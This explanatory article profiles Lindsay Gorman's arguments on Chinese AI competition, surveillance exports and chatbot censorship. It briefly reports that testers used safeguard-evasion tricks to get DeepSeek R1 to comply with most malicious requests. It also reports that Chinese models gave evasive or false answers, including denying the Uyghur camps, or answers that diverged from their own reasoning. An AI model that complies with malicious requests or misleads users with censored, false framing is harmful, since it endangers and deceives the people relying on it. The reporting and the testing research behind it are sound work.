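# Lindsay Gorman on Chinese AI competition and techno-authoritarianism

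## Who Lindsay Gorman is and what she argues

Lindsay Gorman is a physicist and technology policy analyst who writes about the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence, telecommunications and quantum technology. She was a senior adviser in the Biden White House and later ran the technology program of the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe. She argues that the Chinese government steers technology toward both national power and political control, and that Chinese companies export the means of control through the products they sell abroad. She wants democracies to respond by competing together.

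### Career

Gorman studied physics at Princeton and applied physics at Stanford, and published a paper in *Nature Physics* on topological insulators, materials that conduct electricity on their surface but not inside. According to ChinaFile (2020), an online magazine about China, she also programmed computer vision for a self-driving car in the DARPA Urban Challenge, the Pentagon research agency's 2007 contest to build vehicles that could drive themselves through a city. In 2023 she told Congress how her team had rebuilt an ordinary Ford to drive itself, and cited the self-driving industry that followed as proof that American innovation depends more on government money than people think.

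Gorman began her policy career in the office of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and at the National Academy of Sciences. At the Academy, she supported unofficial talks on nuclear and cyber security with Chinese and Russian experts. The profile *Lindsay Gorman*, from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, lists cyber warfare, autonomous vehicles and smart cities among her subjects in those years. She then ran a consulting firm for start-ups and investors before joining the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a bipartisan initiative inside GMF. There she wrote *A Future Internet For Democracies* (Gorman, 2020), which addresses China's position in mobile networks as part of what she called "a contest for the soul of the Future Internet."

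By August 2021 she had left the Alliance. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's profile *Lindsay Gorman* gives the fullest account of her time in the White House. She founded and led the work on AI in the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum in which Washington and Brussels coordinated policy, and led technology projects through the Quad, a group made up of the United States, Australia, India and Japan. She was also the "principal architect" of the Advancing Technology for Democracy agenda, which included multilateral initiatives on export controls (legal limits on selling listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers).

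By June 2023 she was back at the Alliance as head of its technology and geopolitics team, according to the *Lindsay Gorman Biography* (2023) from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. She later became managing director of GMF Technology, a German Marshall Fund program that was in its second year in 2025. She was still running the program in January 2026, according to *Naas Named Senior Vice President and Brussels Office Director*, the Fund's announcement of a new Brussels director. By July the host of a public discussion introduced her as the program's former managing director, and the Fund now describes her the same way. Neither names a new employer.

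### What techno-authoritarianism means

Techno-authoritarianism is a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people, at home or through exported technology. Many writers, including Gorman (2021) in *China's Data Ambitions*, call it "digital authoritarianism". Her colleague Mansted (2020), in *Strong Yet Brittle*, included censorship, propaganda and surveillance under the term, as well as the use of the same tools to manipulate foreign societies.

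Testimony from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) lists licence plate readers, devices that collect data from nearby phones, and police software that tracks a person's movements, electricity use and parcel deliveries. It also lists facial recognition that picks out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. Most of these tools have ordinary uses too, but analysts worry about Beijing combining the data. Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* bases its whole account on Beijing's effort to combine public and private sources from inside and outside China.

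A product can serve this kind of control in two ways, and Gorman relies on both. Its maker can build the control in, as with a camera system trained to recognise an ethnic group. Or the product can be ordinary, but its maker answers to a government that may one day demand its data or a change in what users see. An engineer can check for the first by testing what the camera recognises. The second depends on orders a company may not yet have received, so the argument for it has to rest on Chinese law and on how the Communist Party has treated firms in the past.

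### From networks to apps to AI models

Gorman's main texts and appearances, with their dates, are these:

- October 2020: *A Future Internet For Democracies*, a report with ten findings on Chinese network technology and 47 recommendations.
- August 2021: *China's Data Ambitions*, an essay for the National Bureau of Asian Research on China's data laws, data exports and apps.
- 2023: written testimony to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, the most compact statement of her whole argument. She testified again in 2024.
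- 2025: a public debate on chip export controls with the former Congressman Will Hurd, for the radio program Open to Debate. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Year of GMF Technology in Review*, her side of it was that the controls are an important tool in the AI competition with China. The studies of Chinese technology in Germany, Serbia and Central Asia that GMF Technology published that year are the team's work.
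- Around January 2026: an interview, Bloomberg's *AI, Quantum, And The World Order*, on the US-China contest and the future of TikTok.
- 28 July 2026: the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Global AI Race*, a discussion of who leads in AI and whether the two countries can cooperate on its dangers.

In a 2020 report, she wrote about equipment for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and 6G, its planned successor. She thought American policy focused too much on espionage. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's summary of the report, dominance in infrastructure would create dominance in the industries that run on it, which would affect how democracies govern themselves for decades. The executive summary adds that the Chinese Communist Party has made other countries dependent on its infrastructure before and used that dependence as leverage.

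Gorman turned to apps next, though she had already co-written an article about TikTok in June 2020. Her worry about TikTok is mostly of the second kind described above. American platforms also use opaque algorithms to decide what people see, and Gorman grants that their business model threatens democracy too. But she sees TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as different because it ultimately answers to the Party. She later used the term "autocratic apps" for internet platforms answerable to authoritarian governments. Her evidence in 2021 was suggestive at best. During the Hong Kong protests, hashtags about them were widespread on other large platforms but rare on TikTok, and TikTok's algorithm had reportedly held back material on the repression of Uyghurs. A different user base could explain some of the gap in hashtags. Gorman pointed out that the algorithm is a trade secret, which makes it extremely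 hard to check systematically.

Gorman's work covered AI from the start, but at first as something that data made possible, such as facial recognition, targeted persuasion and more autonomous weapons. In her 2023 testimony, she discussed chatbots, which Chinese rules require to promote "core socialist values", an official list of values. By January 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek unsettled American technology stocks, reporters were calling her about AI models much as they had about Huawei and TikTok.

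In the 2021 essay, Gorman divides the contest over information into content, data and "information architecture", a scheme that covers all three subjects. A mobile network is architecture, an app collects data and ranks content, and a chatbot writes content. The scheme fits least well for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A Chinese model running on a German company's own servers doesn't have to send anything to China, so who its maker answers to is much less of a concern, but whatever the maker trained into the model remains.

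### The chain of claims

Gorman's argument has stayed much the same across these changes of subject. It has five steps, all of which appear in the 2023 testimony. First, technological leadership is now a main form of national power. Second, China pursues it through state-directed development, meaning the government steers industry through plans, subsidies, procurement and pressure on firms. Third, the needs of political control shape the resulting technology. Fourth, exports and technical standards spread those features to other countries. Fifth, democracies must therefore compete, and must do so together. Some steps are matters of fact, some are forecasts, and the last is largely a judgment about what is worth defending.

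Gorman's claim about power is factual in form but hard to measure. She told the committee that technology is "a dominant mode of national power" because it drives economies, advances militaries and lets the leader write global rules. Those effects are real, but she offers no way to weigh them against population, geography or finance. She cited the Australian Strategic Policy Institute on China's position, which put China ahead in 37 of the 44 technologies it tracked, and added that no definitive accounting exists. That caution was needed because the institute counts highly cited research papers, and a country can lead in papers on a technology but trail in making or selling it. In her testimony, she credits China with a lead in far fewer areas: 5G deployment, AI surveillance and parts of quantum communication.

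State direction is the best documented step, because the Chinese government publishes its plans. In the 2021 essay, Gorman traces its plans for "big data", which entered the government's work report in 2014 and got its own action plan in 2015 and a place in the five-year plan that began in 2016. By the end of 2018, 31 provincial-level governments had matching plans, and in 2020 the leadership listed data as a factor of production alongside land, labour, capital and technology. These documents show intent and coordination, but they don't prove that the plans caused China's success, as Gorman claimed when she told Congress that "none of this has been an accident". Her own example, the rise of the telecoms firm Huawei, is more mixed. She attributes it to subsidies and technology transfer, and equally to democratic apathy. The North American firms Lucent and Nortel dominated the market in the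 1990s, but by the end of the next decade Lucent had been sold off and Nortel was bankrupt.

The claim that political control shapes the technology is also factual, and it is stronger for some products than for others. It is true almost by definition where the state is the customer, as with police cameras, or the censor, as with chatbots. Gorman adds a third case, the forced collection of DNA, which she says feeds both surveillance and China's ambitions in biotechnology. The claim is much weaker for a phone chip or a translation model that the same industry makes for ordinary buyers. In 2021 she was also less sure that control and innovation go together. She wrote that China's data rules served both industrial competitiveness and information control, and that whether these aims reinforced each other or collided might decide whether the policy worked. A rule that keeps data inside the country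 helps the censor but may hold back a company that wants to train on data from around the world. If the two aims do collide, control becomes a handicap for China in the race, and there is less reason for alarm.

Gorman's argument about China's influence abroad mixes fact with forecast. According to the 2021 essay, Chinese firms had exported surveillance technology to more than 63 countries, and nobody disputes that the sales took place. Gorman also argues that a "coalescing model of authoritarian governance" spreads with the equipment. Sales figures are not enough to establish this, because a city may buy cameras to catch car thieves, and a repressive government may have been repressive before it bought them. She tends to word her less certain claims cautiously, writing that facial recognition "could" turn safe cities into surveilled ones and that the wish for diverse data "may" be part of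 the motive for collecting it in poorer countries. Her argument about technical standards, the shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together, is also a forecast. She expects firms that write the standards to write their values into them, and expects those values to spread to everyone who adopts the standards.

Gorman's call for democracies to compete together rests partly on values. The 2021 essay says that democracies treat open and verifiable information as essential to choosing leaders, while autocracies treat information as a weapon and fear open access to it. Her call also assumes that allies will hold a common line and that the United States gains from a network of partners that China lacks. Democratic values also limit how democracies can compete. The 2020 report warned them against "authoritarian mimicry", the copying of closed internet policies in the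 name of defending an open internet. A year later Gorman had to answer that charge herself, when she argued for extra scrutiny of platforms from a short list of high-risk countries. She replied that a market closed to a handful of authoritarian states and open to everyone else is still an open market.

### Her vantage point

Gorman has built AI systems and run a government workstream on them, and this experience affects what she notices. She treats technical standards as a serious political matter, which few people do unless they have worked with one. She saw early that foreign data might matter to Chinese firms because a system trained on varied faces and voices works for more customers. She also criticizes firms in her own country. She told Congress that they have at times "aided and abetted" Chinese surveillance, and she says the lure of the Chinese market keeps others quiet.

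Her career also gives her a stake in these policies. She designed an agenda that included multilateral export controls, and in 2025 she defended American chip controls in a public debate. She founded the US-EU work on AI and recommends more allied coordination. This does not make her wrong, and she knows things from negotiating such measures that an outsider does not, but her word alone should not settle whether they work. Some of her sources lean the same way. The 2021 essay cites the head of a Pentagon innovation unit for the claim that China holds more genetic sequencing data on Americans than the United States does. Two of its warnings about health and genetic data come from American counterintelligence officials, whose job is to look for threats.

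Possible financial conflicts of interest are a smaller concern. While writing about 5G for the Alliance in 2020, she also consulted on the subject for Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. GMF Technology has since held events with Microsoft. American technology companies stand to gain when governments shut out Chinese rivals, but there is no sign that these ties have changed what she argues.

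The framing probably matters more. Gorman told Congress that her team works on how democracies can together "outcompete autocrats", and a team with that brief assumes there is a competition to win. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology strategist at the Asia Society who shared the stage with her in Chicago in July 2026, questions the idea of a race in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. A person could accept everything Gorman says about Chinese plans, surveillance and censorship and still agree with Graylin about how to respond.

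## State direction and the export of surveillance technology

The middle steps of Gorman's argument run from plans in Beijing to surveillance within China, then to sales abroad and the bodies that write international standards. The sales often follow the Belt and Road, China's program of building infrastructure in other countries. One paragraph of her July 2023 testimony, the German Marshall Fund's *Ensuring US Leadership in the Critical and Emerging Technologies*, covers most of this. Some links in the sequence have much better evidence than others.

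### Plans, subsidies and the Huawei case

Beijing's published goals cover AI and chips as well as data. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his Brookings Institution testimony to the same House committee, Chan (2026) names a 2017 national AI plan, a newer "AI Plus" program for putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and a $138 billion state venture fund. In 2014 the government also set out to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. Chinese firms had about 41% of their home market for AI chips in 2025, whereas the American company Nvidia had held 90% or more of it before 2023. State planning does not fully explain this growth, since by Chan's account the chip effort accelerated only after Washington cut off Chinese access to foreign suppliers.

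Chinese firms acquire foreign technology through theft and ordinary business deals. Gorman (2023), in *European Approaches and Transatlantic Opportunities for Emerging Technology Competitiveness*, describes a state-sponsored hacking campaign against at least 30 multinational companies. The hackers took designs for fighter jets, missiles, solar equipment and drugs. She notes that these matched Beijing's list of priority technologies, but says the scale of the damage in Europe "remains poorly understood". Foreign firms also often give up know-how legally, as a condition of entry to the Chinese market.

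Gorman's main example of how these practices work together is Huawei, whose rise she pairs with the fall of Lucent and Nortel. In her prepared text, she says both firms were gone by 2008, which is roughly right: Lucent merged with the French firm Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel filed for bankruptcy in January 2009. Huawei, helped by state subsidies and transferred technology, took much of the business they left. But both companies had lost heavily when the telecoms boom collapsed in 2001, and Nortel also had an accounting scandal, so Chinese subsidies were at most one cause of their decline.

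Gorman said that more than 50 countries had Huawei 5G technology by 2023, and that this created "concerning geopolitical and technology dependencies". The figure does not show how much each country depends on Huawei, because a country with a few Huawei base stations counts the same as one that bought its whole network from the company.

Huawei also contributed technology to the 5G standard itself. A standard-essential patent covers a technique that a device must use to comply with a standard, so its owner can ask every manufacturer for a licence fee. In a 2020 report published by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, Gorman wrote that Huawei had made the most technical contributions to 5G "by some measures", and listed disputes over how to count them in a footnote. In 2022 the European Union brought a case at the World Trade Organization over Chinese efforts to stop European companies from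 defending their standard-essential patents in courts outside China.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, talent and infrastructure between its civilian economy and its armed forces. In *National Security Challenges*, Gorman (2024) told a Senate committee that the Pentagon divides the policy into six efforts. The government merges the civilian and defence industrial bases, shares scientific advances across them, and mixes military and civilian experts. It builds military requirements into civilian infrastructure and uses civilian logistics for military purposes. The sixth effort is a wider mobilization system that draws on the whole society in competition and war.

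The policy matters to Gorman because it makes it harder to handle dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, as governments used to. Uranium's enrichment level helps distinguish the two uses, since a power plant needs far less enrichment than a bomb. AI has no comparable measure, and the computers that train a language model can also serve drone swarms or mass surveillance. Gorman argues that fusion makes it hard "to have confidence that any civilian use will stay a civilian use."

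Gorman makes a more careful claim than others do. At the 2023 House hearing, William Evanina, a former head of American counterintelligence, agreed that there is no truly private company in China. Gorman's argument depends only on outsiders being unable to check which firms work for the army. Its weakness is that it applies to almost any advanced product, so it does little to help a government decide which sales are dangerous.

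### How far ahead China is

In 2023, Gorman cited the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's finding that China led in 37 of 44 technologies (84%). That share has since risen. The institute's 2024 update had China ahead in 57 of 64 (89%), according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*. Its 2026 update, which the institute describes in The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, has China ahead in 69 of 74 (93%).

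The institute counts only papers from the past five years that rank among the 10% most cited in their field. It also reports a high risk of Chinese monopoly in 41 technologies, in which China publishes more than three times as many such papers as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. The institute describes the count as an indicator of a country's future technological level, not its present one.

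In the latest update, China overtook the United States in papers on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots. But Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the best Chinese models were still several months or more behind the best American ones. He also said that American firms now share fewer of their most advanced findings, which would lower the American paper count without making American models worse.

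Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has a more basic objection to counts of this kind. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he argues that a country's long-run growth depends less on inventing new technologies than on spreading them through its economy. The United States rose in the late nineteenth century although it was weaker at producing new science than at adopting technology. The Soviet Union after the Second World War had strong science but spread new techniques poorly, and observers who looked at its laboratories overrated its prospects. Ding finds that China today is also much better at innovation than at adoption. This is awkward for Gorman, who told the Senate that economists class AI with electricity and the steam engine, because adoption matters most for technologies of that kind.

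Chinese policy has since moved toward Ding's criterion. Chan says that policymakers in Beijing are not mainly trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work. They want AI in use across the economy, and he describes Chinese developers as running several races at once:

- **Efficiency.** Chinese labs try to get more from fewer chips, for instance with models that switch on only part of their network for each word. They do so largely out of necessity. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.
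- **Adoption.** Many Chinese firms give away open-weight models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, Chinese ones have passed American ones in total downloads.
- **Physical integration.** China puts AI into robots, cars and drones, where its factories give it an advantage. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, though Chan still ranks the American firms Waymo and Tesla first in self-driving.

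In *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models that developers have built from Alibaba's Qwen family. The count is evidence that China can spread its models among developers, but it doesn't measure whether ordinary Chinese businesses use them well. Programmers in Nairobi or San Francisco can add to it even if a Chinese hospital still keeps its records by hand, and Ding is concerned with users like the hospital.

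This evidence supports Gorman's claims about state direction more than her claims about dominance. Beijing does direct AI development, for example through "AI Plus". But Chinese labs economize mostly because resources are scarce, which fits poorly with her account of a long-planned advance.

### Surveillance at home

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists, which is enough to follow a known person from one camera to the next. To pick out Uyghurs, a developer adds a program trained on faces labelled by ethnicity, which estimates whether a stranger belongs to the group. Police can then get an alert about someone they don't know. Gorman says Chinese systems "aim to" do this, which is sensible wording because intent is easier to establish than accuracy. Even an inaccurate system affects people, since anyone it wrongly flags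 still has to deal with the police.

In 2019 a Dutch security researcher found that SenseNets, a Chinese security contractor, had accidentally left a facial recognition database open on the internet. The database tracked the movements of more than 2.5 million people in Xinjiang. In *Foreign Policy* that March, Gorman and Schrader treated the company as part of a larger problem. They argued that American technology firms were lending expertise, reputation and technology to Chinese surveillance companies, "wittingly or otherwise."

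Her other example is DNA, which she says the Chinese government has gathered in forced blood drives to build the world's largest DNA database. Unlike camera footage, a DNA sample from one person can lead police to a brother or cousin who never gave one, because relatives share much of their DNA. Her concern about China's ambitions in biotechnology rests largely on BGI, a Chinese genetics company. In 2012 American regulators let BGI buy Complete Genomics, a Californian firm. Washington has since restricted exports to several BGI affiliates, citing the risk that their genetic data work contributes to surveillance, but Gorman points out that most of BGI's more than 200 subsidiaries are not covered. She calls the affair "a complete failure of imagination". Regulators did miss a risk, but this doesn't show that data from BGI's foreign business ends up with the Chinese police.

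The evidence on American firms' involvement is stronger now than when Gorman raised the issue. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, links several of the largest American technology companies to the system. According to SCETV's *How U.S. Tech Created China’s Police State* (2025), a broadcast interview with Kang, the companies kept selling despite warnings about how Chinese customers used their products. *China’s System of Oppression in Xinjiang*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes Western firms selling Chinese companies chips and storage equipment that China could not yet replace.

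Companies have defended such sales as help with ordinary policing. Asked to comment for Axios' *How U.S. tech powers China's surveillance state* (2018), the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher said it was proud of the positive uses of DNA identification. American investors also helped fund Chinese AI companies. According to a chart at the 2023 House hearing, deals with at least one American investor accounted for 37% of the money these companies raised from 2015 to 2022. That share includes the other investors' money in those deals, so the American contribution was smaller.

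Domestic surveillance also made Chinese firms more capable. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have found that a police contract gives a company access to government data, such as street camera footage, which it can use to train its software. Firms that won these contracts then developed more products and became more likely to export. This is the best support for Gorman's view that control at home and success abroad are part of one process.

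### Exports and standards

At the 2023 hearing, a congressman asked Gorman whether Chinese surveillance could become common around the world. She said it could, and that the technology "is propping up autocrats worldwide". DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes exports driven mainly by companies, with the state making sales easier. Chinese firms offer low prices and sell networks, data centres and applications as a bundle. A city that has bought one part has a reason to buy the next from the same supplier, and replacing any of it becomes expensive. State policy banks help close the deals.

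Standards could spread the same features without a sale. If a standard for camera databases included a field for ethnicity, manufacturers everywhere would build it in, whatever their own governments thought of it. Gorman found in a 2020 report that China outnumbered the United States almost two to one in participation and leadership in the standards bodies that matter for future networks. She also accused the UN's telecommunications agency of serving as a mouthpiece for Beijing's AI agenda. These findings show China's presence in the standards bodies, but to show that Chinese values have entered the standards, she would need to identify particular clauses that Chinese delegates proposed, that the bodies adopted, and that make repression easier.

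### The digital stack

Gorman's colleagues have tried to measure Chinese presence country by country. *China and the Digital Information Stack in the Global South* (German Marshall Fund, 2022), by Barros, Kohlenberg and Soula, sets out the method and builds on her 2020 report. It divides a country's technology into five layers (network infrastructure, devices, applications, content and governance) and looks for Chinese companies in each. It covers Thailand, Myanmar, Uganda, Nigeria and Jamaica. The German Marshall Fund's 2025 *Wired for Influence* series, which covers Germany, Serbia and three Central Asian countries, replaces the content layer with data infrastructure, meaning cloud services and data centres.

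The method is good at identifying risky combinations of Chinese technology. For example, a Chinese phone on a Chinese network that stores its data in a Chinese cloud is a bigger worry than a Chinese phone on a European network. The method is less good at distinguishing the presence of Chinese technology from harm done with it. *China's Digital Inroads in the Global South* (The Diplomat, 2022) reports that Ugandan authorities used Chinese equipment to spy on the political opposition, while Jamaican leaders had only said they were open to Chinese help with public safety. The team wants more scrutiny in both countries, but only Uganda is a case of repression. The underlying data are also limited. According to the Hudson Institute's *Wired for Influence*, David Feith, a fellow at the institute, said at a German Marshall Fund panel that nobody has reliable figures on how far Western countries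 depend on Chinese technology.

### Why governments buy

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) carried out the most systematic test of the export claim in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started from the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance, then searched company websites, news coverage and a financial database for more sales of facial recognition AI. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the exporter in 250 deals and the United States in 215. They compared these deals with United Nations data on trade in other advanced technologies to separate what is special about surveillance from China's general strength as an exporter.

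Among the 100 largest economies, China sold surveillance AI to 83 countries and the United States to 57. China's sales split almost evenly between mature democracies and the rest. After the economists controlled for wealth, distance and China's other exports, however, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The equivalent American figure was close to zero. Some American firms banned such sales from 2018 onward, but the Chinese pattern also appears, more weakly, in earlier deals.

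The timing of purchases gives the best clue to the buyers' motives. In autocracies and weak democracies, a large rise in political unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that same year. The estimate is imprecise, but the economists found no increase in the years before or after the unrest. They also found none in mature democracies or for American surveillance AI. Purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern.

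These results suggest that buyers' demand better explains the timing of government purchases than Chinese promotion does. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to import the technology, and Chinese construction investment did not rise with unrest. The economists could not test whether Beijing quietly subsidises sales to friendly autocrats, or whether Chinese products are simply better for repression, so promotion may still help explain why these governments choose China. The data come largely from company announcements, include the price of only about one deal in twenty, and stop in 2021.

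Gorman claims that a model of government spreads with the equipment, but buyers' motives also matter. A ruler who orders cameras during a wave of protests already wants control, and China supplies a better tool for it. Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They interpret the purchases and the decline as results of the same turn toward control, not as cause and effect. Of the 21 such countries that bought the most during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. These small numbers fit a narrower version of Gorman's argument, in which Chinese technology helps existing autocrats stay in power. American technology may do the same, since elections also got worse where these governments bought American systems during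 unrest, though that estimate is less certain.

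## Censored chatbots and Chinese frontier models

Chinese law treats the company behind a chatbot much like a publisher and holds it responsible for what the chatbot writes. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, and two months later Gorman (2023), in *The United States, Europe, and China*, described them to the commission that advises Congress on China. The draft would have required output to reflect core socialist values, and providers to apply to the regulator for a security assessment and answer for the content their systems produced. She thought competitiveness was one motive for the draft, but that Beijing also feared text, images and video that might spread liberal ideas or weaken the Party.

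### The rules and the standard behind them

The final rules took effect in August 2023 and kept all three requirements in a narrower form. Only services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people need the security assessment. The rules also exempt companies that develop a model but don't offer it to the public in mainland China. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, services must still uphold core socialist values, and must not incite the overthrow of the socialist system, harm the nation's image or undermine national unity.

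An engineer can't test a model against wording that vague, so China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical standard, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard that builds on it took effect in November 2025. Compliance is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to pass its security assessment has good reason to follow the 2024 document's numbers:

- **Training data.** Developers must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful information.
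- **General output.** The company keeps at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. When people check a random sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable.
- **Questions to refuse.** The company keeps at least 500 questions that the model should decline, and the model must decline at least 95% of them.
- **Questions to answer.** It also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may decline no more than 5% of them.

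Because of the limit on unnecessary refusals, a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and its answers have to be acceptable.

### Midjourney and free expression

Gorman's example of Chinese censorship affecting users elsewhere was Midjourney, an American company that makes an AI image generator. Midjourney blocked images of Xi Jinping but allowed satire of other political leaders, although users could at first get around the block fairly easily. Its chief executive, David Holz, wrote on the chat service Discord that the company wanted to "minimize drama" and that access for people in China was "more important than your ability to generate satire."

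Holz presented this as a business decision rather than obedience to an order. That makes the example more troubling in one way, since the company stopped a user in Ohio from mocking a foreign ruler because it hoped to keep a market. But this was one product's filter in 2023, so it doesn't show how common such decisions are among Western AI companies.

Gorman used the example to argue that free expression "should not receive a pass" when the US-EU technology council and the G7 discussed AI, at a time when deepfakes, algorithmic harms and the threat of AI-driven extinction were getting a lot of attention. She did not say that these other worries were mistaken. Governments can test for both political censorship and dangerous misuse, and a model can do badly on both. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, cites US government tests of R1, the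 model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous. When testers used common tricks for getting around safeguards, R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for similar American models.

### What Gorman has said about DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, shares in the American chip company Nvidia fell by about 17% in a day. Hoskins and Edwards report in *US tech stocks steady after DeepSeek AI app shock* that the fall cut the company's value by almost $600 billion. Gorman discussed the model on BBC News. The German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025) lists her topics as the long-term effects of export controls, the influence of Chinese regulation on AI development, and the value of working with allies, but does not quote her.

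Few of her quoted remarks from those weeks concern AI models. She told Radio Free Asia that if the United States focused only on cutting-edge advances and neglected their use in industry, "then China will take the lead, and that's a real risk." Her point, which does not concern censorship, is close to Jeffrey Ding's argument that adoption matters more than invention.

Gorman addressed censorship more directly in her May 2025 debate on chip controls. Open to Debate's *Can the U.S. Outpace China in AI Through Chip Controls?* quotes her asking who in the audience had questioned the model about Xi or Tiananmen Square. She said the answer is "Let's talk about something else." An editor's bracket in the program's newsletter identifies the model as ChatGPT, almost certainly by mistake, because the sentence comes from DeepSeek's standard refusal. Gorman concluded that democracies must not let an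 autocratic government shape "the most consequential technologies of our era."

There is even less on record from Gorman about later Chinese models. In January 2026 she told Bloomberg to expect a breakneck race between the two countries in innovation and adoption, but the summary in the German Marshall Fund's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2026) mentions no particular Chinese model. Her public argument about chatbots is therefore based mostly on her reading of the 2023 rules and on one well-known refusal, while other people have done the testing.

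### One question, three versions of DeepSeek

What DeepSeek's technology does with a question about Tiananmen or the Uyghur camps depends on which version a person uses.

Most people use R1 through DeepSeek's own app or website. Meyer (2025) tested it there in January 2025 for *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, asking about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The chatbot began typing an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and offered to talk about something else. It did the same with several paragraphs on human rights violations against Uyghurs. The model could evidently write these answers, and separate software probably checked the text as it appeared and removed it. A refusal of this kind is therefore better evidence about DeepSeek's service than about the model.

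A person can also download a model and run it without DeepSeek's app. The full R1 is too large for a laptop, so Meyer used a small version that DeepSeek had made through distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's output. This version answered both questions that the app had censored. It also described Xi Jinping but refused to say whether he had done anything bad, although it readily answered the same question about Donald Trump. Meyer wasn't using the app, so the refusal must have come from the model's training.

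Training can also produce a false answer instead of a refusal. In July 2026, CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, asked a newer open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, about the Uyghur detention camps. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the model answered that there was no evidence the camps existed. CTGT then used V4 Flash's output to train its own model. When asked the same question, the new model answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities."

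CTGT tested the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a question about China with a similar one that did not mention China, which helps distinguish political censorship from a general tendency to refuse. AI models from four American companies graded the answers, and CTGT concluded that the censorship had not carried over. But it tested only one pairing of models and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. CTGT had built the new model for financial calculations, so the training text may have contained little about Xinjiang, and the model may have retained information about the camps from earlier training. If so, a company that trained a model on DeepSeek's answers about history or politics might get a very different result.

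### Official framing without refusals

Refusals are easy to notice but seem to be a small part of the problem. Three researchers at the University of Southern California gave R1 more than 600 questions that the Chinese government would consider sensitive. ChinaFile reports that fewer than 2% of them produced no answer. Because R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, the researchers could also look for content that appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the answer. In more than 11% of cases, the final answer did not match the reasoning or the question.

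That figure is a rough measure of censorship. Some of the mismatches may be ordinary mistakes, but the method also can't detect bias that already appears in the reasoning, because the reasoning and the answer would then agree. The few refusals and many evasive answers are about what one would expect from the Chinese standard, which penalizes developers whose models refuse too often.

The China Media Project, a research group, argues that testers pay too much attention to forbidden topics. The Party also shapes how people discuss permitted subjects, a practice it calls public opinion guidance. When the group asked R1 about natural disasters in China, the model treated government data as infallible, described the official response as effective and humane, and left out critics or explained them away. The group also found that answers repeating the official position word for word became much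 more common after DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, although it gives no figure for the increase. In a separate test, its researchers got Alibaba's Qwen3 to list the points it would follow when asked about China's international reputation, which included avoiding negative or critical statements.

Some of this framing survives attempts to remove it. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on topics it knew Beijing censored and released the result as R1-1776. When the China Media Project asked this model in Chinese about Taiwanese identity, it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China "since ancient times", much as the original R1 would have. Another American company, Bespoke Labs, trained a model on R1's output. That model's answers were more balanced overall, but it made the same claim about Taiwan.

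These results don't necessarily contradict CTGT's. Perplexity started from DeepSeek's weights and seems to have corrected them mainly for people writing in Western languages. Bespoke Labs started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the line about Taiwan could have come from Alibaba instead of DeepSeek. The China Media Project reports examples rather than rates, so it shows that official framing can survive but not how often. A company can probably remove much of the censorship if it chooses its starting model well and tests in Chinese as well as English.

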